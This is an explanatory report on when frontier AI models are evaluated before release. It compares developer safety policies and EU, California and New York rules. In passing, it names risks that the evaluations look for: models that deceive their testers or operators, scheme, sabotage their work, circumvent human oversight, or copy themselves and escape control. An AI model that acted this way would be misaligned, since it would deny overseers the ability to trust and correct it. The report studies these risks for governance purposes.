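# When frontier AI models must be evaluated before release, and how mature the evaluations are

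## What pre-deployment evaluations are and what sets them off

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before the developer releases the model to users. The practice developed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and a short list of severe harms: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, AI research that runs without people, and models that deceive their operators or escape their control. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first corporate policy of this type in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

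Under most of these policies, the developer names some dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards or holds a model back if it finds them. This general approach doesn't specify which models to test or when.

### One model, from training to general release

Before training a model, a developer's researchers estimate how much computation the run will use. They measure this in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and the largest runs exceed 10^25 FLOP. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a first screening of models at this stage. Some developers set a FLOP threshold below which a model skips dangerous-capability tests, unless it has a special ability that the threshold would miss, as a model trained mainly on biological sequences might.

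In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Its developer can already measure how well it predicts scientific or technical passages and compare that with earlier models. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, may reveal little at this point, because a model without fine-tuning often answers questions too poorly for its score to mean much. Post-training then turns the raw model into an assistant or an agent, through worked examples and rewards for good answers. The most thorough tests usually happen near the end, once the developer has a launch candidate. One problem is that the version evaluators test differs from the version that ships. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are trying out tests on a snapshot close to the released version, with automated checks that later changes stay within bounds, but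 these techniques are not yet reliable.

Meanwhile the developer's own staff may have started to use the model, so a "pre-deployment" test can come after the model is already in use. This internal deployment matters more for some risks than for others. An amateur who wants help with a poison cannot reach a model that only employees can use. But a model that acts on its own inside the company's systems or deceives its testers can do damage before any customer sees it, and so can a spy who steals the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers part of this gap. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed.

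The next stage is limited release, in which the developer gives the model to trusted partners, red-teamers (people who attack it on purpose to find weaknesses), or a small group of users under tight usage caps. Some developers continue testing during this stage if early signs point to low risk. General release then opens the model to anyone with an account, or to anyone at all if the developer publishes the weights. A developer can patch or withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall weights that others have already copied, so an open-weight release depends much more on earlier testing.

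### Triggers and thresholds

The word "threshold" can refer to an evaluation trigger or a capability threshold, and people often confuse the two. An evaluation trigger is the condition that makes an evaluation due, so it applies before anyone has tested the model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once evaluators judge that a model has reached it. One of Anthropic's current capability thresholds is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A FLOP count can be a reason to test a model for this ability, but it can't establish whether the model has it.

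The field's terminology makes it easy to confuse evaluation triggers with other kinds of thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists "compute thresholds" beside capability thresholds and risk thresholds (limits on the estimated probability and size of a harm), as if they served the same purpose. It concludes, however, that compute is at best a first filter for models that may need a closer look, which makes a compute threshold used this way an evaluation trigger.

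The distinction matters because the trigger and the capability threshold can fail separately. If a large model meets the trigger and turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost some days or weeks of work. But nobody tests a small model that has a dangerous ability and meets no trigger, so the capability threshold is never applied, however carefully it was written. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a compute cut-off can cause both errors by excluding small models with harmful abilities and overwhelming evaluators with large benign ones.

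A developer can treat a model as having reached a threshold even if no test has caught it doing something dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

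### Five kinds of trigger

The conditions that make an evaluation due fall into five kinds.

- Computation. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a full evaluation fell due once a model was at least four times ahead of the last fully evaluated one in "effective compute", a measure explained below.
- Elapsed time. The same policy required a full evaluation once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up since the last one.
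- A release or material change. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposed in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before 2025, that evaluators should test again when a developer connects a released model to new tools such as web search.
- An early-warning test score. The AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme in which quick automated tests came first, and a surprising or worrying result set off slower work by human experts.
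- An outside request. CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported.

Outside requests for testing can be hard for the public to track. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A month later, the government had still not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

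Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, which raw FLOP totals miss. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to what K times the training compute would have produced. If a developer doubles the FLOP and also finds algorithms that get twice as much out of each one, effective compute rises fourfold and meets the fourfold trigger. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and kept the option of replacing it.

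A trigger of this kind works only with a large enough safety buffer, which is the margin between the last evaluated model and the point at which a capability threshold might be crossed. Suppose the last evaluated model has effective compute E and a dangerous ability would appear at 10E. The next test is due at 4E, which leaves a factor of 2.5 to spare. If the ability would appear at 3E instead, a model could cross the threshold before the next test is due. For this case, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the officer in charge of the policy to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step when a model came out just below a threshold. The weak point is that nobody knows in advance at what level of effective compute the ability will appear.

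### What the tests measure

Capability tests ask what a model can do when somebody tries hard to make it do it. Evaluators often run them on a version with few or no trained refusals, since a refusal could hide an ability that a determined attacker would get at anyway. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to go about it:

- The cheapest compares the new model with an older one on benchmarks. If it scores consistently lower than a model that the developer already judged safe, that may be enough, and the work takes days.
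- A more demanding test looks for one skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as troubleshooting laboratory work in virology. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.
- The most realistic simulates a large part of an attack, for instance by giving novices a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure and comparing those who have the model with those who do not. Such studies cost too much to repeat for every model.

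Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do without outside pressure, such as whether it lies to users or sabotages work it has agreed to do. High capability doesn't imply such tendencies, and a model that has them may lack the skill to do much harm. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against people trying to get round them.

A single exercise can yield more than one of these results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built DualChem with CAISI and ran about 30 frontier models on it. As a measure of capability, the models were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. They also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use. This is evidence about their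 safeguards, but it is somewhat ambiguous because people ask many dual-use questions for innocent reasons.

All capability results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. They also depend on the harness, the software that provides the model's tools and memory and sets its number of attempts. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave up too early. The AI Security Institute wrote that it was still a long way from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor might. Scores can also be too high if testers tune their methods on the tasks they later use for testing, so the institute used separate tasks for tuning and testing.

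Improvements in elicitation also reduce the safety buffer after release, because a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools published later. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving extra room for better techniques or giving results an expiry date.

Developers report the results in a system card (some call it a model card), which describes a model's evaluations and safeguards and is normally published with a release. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the risk from its models as a group. It promises one every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything.

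### Who runs the tests

Developers still do much of the testing themselves, and they increasingly test throughout development, not only before launch, Business Standard reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Most frontier developers keep their testing teams separate from the people who build the models, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

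UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, come up throughout this subject. UK AISI tests frontier models for misuse, autonomous behaviour, effects on society and the strength of their safeguards. CAISI is part of the US standards agency NIST and had been renamed CAISSI by October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. An Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

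Evaluators outside government include METR, a non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research focuses on deception and scheming, where a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. Specialist firms such as Scale AI supply particular tests or expertise, often in one field like chemistry or cybersecurity.

### An update without new pretraining

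Suppose a developer fully evaluates a model in January and releases it in February. In April, it ships an update with no new pretraining, but with more post-training on long software tasks and the new ability to browse the web and run code.

A compute threshold probably does not trigger an evaluation here. If the rule counts only pretraining, total compute has not changed. If it counts all training, the total has risen, but that matters only if the model was already close to the threshold. Effective compute, as Anthropic defined it, measured gains in the pretrained model, which has not changed since January.

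If a six-month interval between evaluations starts in January, the next evaluation is due in July, three months after users got the new version. The date is the same whether the update was trivial or transformed the model. Anthropic knew this was crude, but it used calendar time for fine-tuning and better tools because it had no metric for their effect.

A rule about material changes applies to the April update if it defines change broadly enough. The AI Security Institute's list of changes included both new tools and fine-tuning for a specific domain. A rule that covers only new models might not cover the update if the developer releases it under the old name. Some rules depend on whether a model has become "significantly more capable", as Anthropic's current one does for extra analyses between Risk Reports. The developer then needs some evidence about capability before it can tell whether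 the rule applies.

An early-warning score could supply that evidence if someone reruns the quick tests on the updated model with the new tools attached. The January harness had no browser, so tests run with it would miss part of what changed. Measurements taken on the pretrained model would show no change.

Outside evaluators such as UK AISI or CAISI can ask to test the update in April if the developer tells them it is coming. If they learn of it from the release announcement, they can still ask, but the evaluation will no longer be pre-deployment.

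## What developers' policies say about when a model must be evaluated

Whether the developer in the example above has to test its April update depends mostly on its own policy. Companies write these policies, can revise them whenever they like, and usually decide what unclear wording in them means. A policy's text shows what a company has committed to, but readers need other evidence, such as dated test results or a compliance review, to tell whether the company kept the commitment.

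### The first rules: multiples of compute

The earliest policies called for evaluations after a set increase in effective compute. Anthropic's September 2023 policy set the threshold at four times the last evaluated level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), from that December, used a factor of two and also called for testing after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, used a factor of six. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval for evaluations to catch gains from fine-tuning.

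If effective compute grows a hundredfold over several generations of models, a rule requiring an evaluation at each twofold increase would lead to six evaluations, a fourfold rule to three, and a sixfold rule to two.

Anthropic paired its fourfold step in effective compute with a sixfold safety buffer. If a model at effective compute E passed its evaluation, a dangerous ability was not supposed to appear before 6E. The next evaluation was due at 4E, which left a factor of 1.5 to spare. The buffer depended on testers being able to use tests of one model to predict what another with six times the effective compute would do.

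### Anthropic's 2024 compliance review

In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't make such predictions with confidence. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four places where it fell short of the 2023 text during the first year:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous ability without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
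- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The company was assessing its own conduct, and an outsider can't tell from its assessment whether the list is complete. The admissions still have some value as evidence, because they didn't benefit the company and outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them.

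The three-day delay is probably the least important lapse. Weak elicitation matters more, although Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. The missing buffer undermines the trigger, because the fourfold step was safe only if the sixfold margin existed.

Anthropic responded by loosening the rules it had found hard to follow. Version 2.0 of the policy, effective 15 October 2024, kept the fourfold step but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained in the policy's change log that three-month deadlines had led its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over work on better methods. The new version also removed the sixfold buffer and a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation. Evaluators now had to match the effort they expected from real adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling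 and research would change the results.

The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but the rule did not ensure this. When Anthropic doubled the interval, it also stopped requiring a measured buffer, so it had more time between tests and no firm figure for how much time was safe.

Version 2.0 also changed the role of the tests. Anthropic had previously named its evaluations in advance, but it now required an argument that a model was still well below each capability threshold, an approach that version 2.2 kept. Anthropic reasoned that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. One former capability threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, became a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model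 further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would no longer apply automatically.

The two 2025 revisions did not change the fourfold and six-month triggers. In version 2.1, from March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the evaluations for its next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. Version 2.2, from May, changed only which company insiders Anthropic's security measures had to guard against.

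### Why version 3 does not name the deciding tests

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research and development, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic had promised such a report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a new kind of trigger, based on comparison with a named earlier model rather than on total compute or a date.

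Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the announcement that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company couldn't establish whether they had passed it.

Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. The tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either, because a good score doesn't show that someone could make a weapon with the model's help. Anthropic looked for stronger evidence and supported a large laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

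A developer that wants to name the deciding test in advance must therefore choose between a quick test that may be inconclusive even if the next model passes it and a slow one whose results describe an older model. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company can't give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead of set tests, Anthropic recommends requiring every frontier developer to make a strong argument for safety at each threshold.

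Anthropic acknowledged the drawback that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It preferred that third parties decide which developers must supply an argument and whether the argument is good enough. For now, Anthropic makes both decisions about its own models.

The ambiguity that Anthropic describes is a good reason not to set a pass mark years ahead, but a weaker reason not to commit to when models will be tested. A company can promise to evaluate every new model before release without knowing exactly how it will interpret the scores. Version 3 does keep a regular schedule, but for a report that covers the company's models as a group.

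### Risk Reports and the updates between them

Version 3.0 introduced Anthropic's Risk Reports. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and some internal ones. It must give their evaluation results, describe the safeguards, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Since a new model can appear between reports, Anthropic also promises "off-cycle" analyses, which are the closest thing in the current policy to a requirement triggered by a release.

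Anthropic has changed its off-cycle rule. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, required an analysis when the company publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report. Since version 3.3, from 26 May, the comparison has been with every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. The July change log lists no further change to the rule.

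Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in March, releases a much stronger model in April with a full analysis in its system card, and releases a slightly better one in May. The policy's April wording would require a separate analysis of the May model, because it is far more capable than anything in the March report. The current wording wouldn't, because the April model is now the point of comparison. This avoids an analysis that would mostly repeat the April one. A model without a public analysis doesn't become the new point of comparison, so small improvements can't add up unnoticed as long as Anthropic judges them correctly.

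The rule for internal models also changed. In version 3.1, the 30-day deadline for an analysis applied to internal models that posed significant new risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. The current rule concerns only high-stakes misalignment and automated research. The 30 days still start when Anthropic determines that the model qualifies, so the time taken to reach that determination does not count toward the deadline.

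Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. It allows a Risk Report to describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted to avoid adding very recent developments at short notice, again choosing thoroughness over speed.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research several times within five months. In February, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under the April definition, Anthropic would cross the threshold if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress was, plausibly because of automated research, twice as fast as it would be without substantial help from AI. In July, Anthropic added that a model doesn't cross the threshold when overall progress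 is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wrote that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These definitions also affect outside scrutiny. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. If AI tools double the rate of progress while other sources of progress run out, the threshold would arguably be crossed under the April definition, but it would not be crossed under the July one. Anthropic may be right that the July definition captures the danger better, but the new definition also changed when an external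 review is required.

### What OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers

OpenAI abandoned compute multiples in favour of a judgment about plausibility. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. A Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could come about, which measures would prevent it, and how much risk remains. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

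- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
- agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier, including significant agents used only inside the company
- significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as publishing the weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, if they make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability

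The April update from the earlier example would probably fall under the third of these, since web browsing and code execution are significant new features. It is less clear whether the extra post-training qualifies, because it counts as an incremental update and the relevant example applies only if OpenAI notices an unexpectedly large gain. Oddly, this wording leaves out a large gain that the company expected, although the general rule about plausible chances should cover it.

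OpenAI adds in a footnote that a model fine-tuned, distilled or compressed from one below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. "High" is the lower of the framework's two levels of dangerous capability, below "Critical". If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, decides.

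Before deployment, every covered model goes through automated tests that OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. Each test has a score, set beforehand, that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, hasn't crossed it, or needs more evidence to tell. If more evidence is needed, the group can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or independent evaluators. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

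OpenAI chose this two-stage design because it was releasing improved models more often. Advances in reasoning had let it add capabilities with less training, so it needed tests it could repeat quickly, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests were still reliable. It also treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it will reassess its evaluations as needed when elicitation techniques improve.

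OpenAI's framework can apply before release. If the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it evaluates a checkpoint, a saved version of the unfinished model. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Outside testing is much more conditional, because OpenAI must first decide that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and it then works with third parties "when available and feasible".

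In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, AI Lab Watch found the 2025 text clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together. It also welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. Its main complaint was that the framework was underspecified. The sections on safeguards generally don't set a level of assurance that OpenAI must reach, so AI Lab Watch concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The trigger is also underspecified, since OpenAI gives no figure for how likely a "plausible chance" has to be.

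### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said its earlier Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework uses the laws' definitions of which models are covered, including their compute thresholds, which the Preparedness Framework does not use. Models within its scope undergo a set of scalable evaluations before deployment. The new framework applies to external deployments and, "in some cases", to internal ones where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

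The main addition concerns what happens after release. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities is one of its examples. For its most capable models, it will also decide every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three situations:

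- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code of practice

OpenAI could therefore skip the update at a model's six-month check because a successor is three weeks away, even if the model has changed a good deal. That makes sense if the successor arrives on time. But the framework has no rule for a delayed release, so users might keep using the older model for months while relying on an outdated report.

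OpenAI also describes "light touch" evaluations, which could serve as early-warning tests for minor updates. It says only that it "may from time to time" run them when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. It uses the same permissive language for advice from outside experts.

For one category of risk, harmful manipulation (such as influence operations), OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than evaluating models before deployment.

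### The revision announced in August 2026

Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By then, its unreleased Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new version by early December.

The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, which discussed Astra's safeguards and still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI broke no firm promise, since it had only said it expected to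 update the framework first, but readers now have to piece together its rules for Critical models from several documents.

The most recent of these, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, also requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The stages are research in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), practical use by employees, and release to outsiders, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each one. If the company follows this rule, a review comes before employees use a model for everyday work. The 2025 framework is less definite because it covers internal agents only if they represent a substantial increase in capability.

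OpenAI wrote that the new requirements slow down its releases, and cited its decisions to pause internal training and hold back one model. But the post describes current practice and is not a revised framework. It says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations, so it is unclear how involved the company's oversight bodies are.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

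The frameworks the other large developers published in 2025 also rely heavily on judgment. Amazon's February framework calls for evaluating a new frontier model during training and before deployment. Amazon also promises to re-evaluate a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its capabilities. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, describes an initial screening during pretraining, after pretraining and again before deployment for early signs of dangerous ability. A model that shows such signs gets a deeper assessment.

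Meta's February 2025 framework is organised around outcomes, so the company asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a particular catastrophic scenario. This test concerns capability thresholds more than timing. xAI's August 2025 framework sets numerical limits for test results, such as a model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Companies revise these policies often, so the rules now in force may differ.

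### The main texts compared

The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's two frameworks. OpenAI's November 2026 post adds the reviews between stages described above.

| | Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A Risk Report every three to six months; a separate analysis for a public model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | A new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Deployment of a model that meets the legal definitions; a six-monthly decision on whether to update the report |
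| Minor updates | No separate analysis unless the update makes the model significantly more capable | Covered if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly, or if a change in deployment makes earlier reports inapplicable | Report updated after material changes, with exemptions at the six-monthly check; optional light-touch tests |
| Internal deployment | Analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks | Covers significant agents that substantially advance the frontier; Critical models need safeguards during development | Covered in some cases, for risks from models that circumvent oversight |
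| Outside testing | External tests "as appropriate"; review of the Risk Report required for some models | If OpenAI decides that deeper testing is warranted, and "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may" use outside evaluators |

Anthropic's column mostly concerns publishing an analysis. The company must include evaluation results in a Risk Report, but the report can come out months after a model's release. OpenAI's two frameworks tie the tests themselves to deployment, so their rule for pre-deployment evaluation is clearer once OpenAI has decided that a model is covered.

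### Flexible rules and who applies them

The companies' best argument for flexibility is their experience with fixed rules. Anthropic found that its three-month deadline led to hurried tests and that nobody could measure its numerical buffer. Keeping both rules would have forced it to choose between repeated technical violations and claims of precision it couldn't support. Fixed rules can also misdirect effort, since a test that the board approved last year may be too easy for this year's model.

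Flexibility also lets a company act on what it learns. Anthropic changed its thresholds and tests after finding the old ones ambiguous, and OpenAI could add reviews before internal deployment without waiting for a new framework. A company strictly bound by its first policy would still be applying ideas from 2023, when its models were mostly chatbots.

The criticism of a flexible rule is that the developer decides when it applies. Nearly every trigger in the table depends on a word such as "significantly", "materially" or "plausible", and the company that wants to release the model interprets that word. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, company leaders decide whether the framework covers a model and what to do about the results. Even conscientious leaders face commercial pressure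 to release a model, and when a case is unclear, they can more easily justify skipping a test.

Quick tests on every update would give the developer at least some evidence for these judgments. OpenAI mentions such tests but doesn't promise to run them each time.

Fixed rules also make failures visible. Because its policy contained a deadline, Anthropic could report that its evaluations were three days late. If it now releases a model and wrongly judges it to be only slightly better than the last one, it misses no deadline and omits no required document, so a compliance review may never catch the mistake. The three-to-six-month interval for Risk Reports is still easy to check, but the judgments about individual models are much harder to verify.

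Anthropic's policy provides some protection against this. About once a year, Anthropic will commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. Employees can also report possible violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive the full Risk Reports. However, the outside review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the company made and recorded a determination without asking whether it was correct.

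It might be better to fix some dates and occasions for evaluation but leave the choice of tests open. A developer could run a short set of tests before releasing any new model or substantial update, then judge which results need closer investigation. This would avoid most of the rushed evaluations that caused problems for Anthropic in 2024, and it would give outsiders a record to check. Companies would still have to define a substantial update, but they could use observable features such as new tools, additional training or the publication of weights.

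OpenAI has since proposed common capability thresholds for the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Under the plan, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set capability level. The proposal doesn't change what OpenAI's own policy requires.

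OpenAI would base the levels largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, together with other evaluations. A shared measure would give each company less freedom to decide when its obligations begin. But perplexity has some of the same weaknesses as effective compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published the figures for its own models, but InfoCom reported that they come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open how the levels would be enforced and what part governments would play.

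## What governments require or ask for before release

OpenAI's proposal leaves open what governments would do, but the European Union, California and New York have already passed laws on frontier models. The US federal government and the United Kingdom ask developers for access, which no statute requires them to give. The legal texts are good evidence of what companies must do, but a weak guide to what officials will enforce. The EU has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

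### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across society or the economy. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that a model will pass it, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model just as capable.

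The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't, such as Meta, have to show this another way.

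Under the Code, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The developer also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as after a set time, at a certain amount of compute, or when the model gets new tools.

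The developer must send the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The Code doesn't require the office to approve the report before release, so a developer can send the report and release the model on the same day. The office would then read about the risks after users have access.

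The developer must also get qualified independent evaluators to test the model, unless the developer searched early, for example through a public call, and couldn't find any. Independent testing is also not required if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. To meet that standard, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The developer must also have no reason to expect new ways of causing harm, and must know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would raise the risk.

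This exemption saves outside evaluators from testing a cheaper copy of a model they recently examined. It applies to each risk separately, so a model can be exempt for biology and still need outside testing for hacking. The exemption's weakness is that the developer runs the benchmarks and decides what differences it can foresee. If the benchmarks miss an ability, the independent evaluators who might have found it don't get to test the model.

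The Code is stricter about updates than most company policies. If a deliberate change to a model undermines the developer's earlier case for accepting the risk, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The April update in the earlier example, which added web browsing and code execution, would probably need one if those tools made the model much better at anything dangerous.

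The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications (statute text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the law's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same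 compute and revenue thresholds and much of the same wording (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

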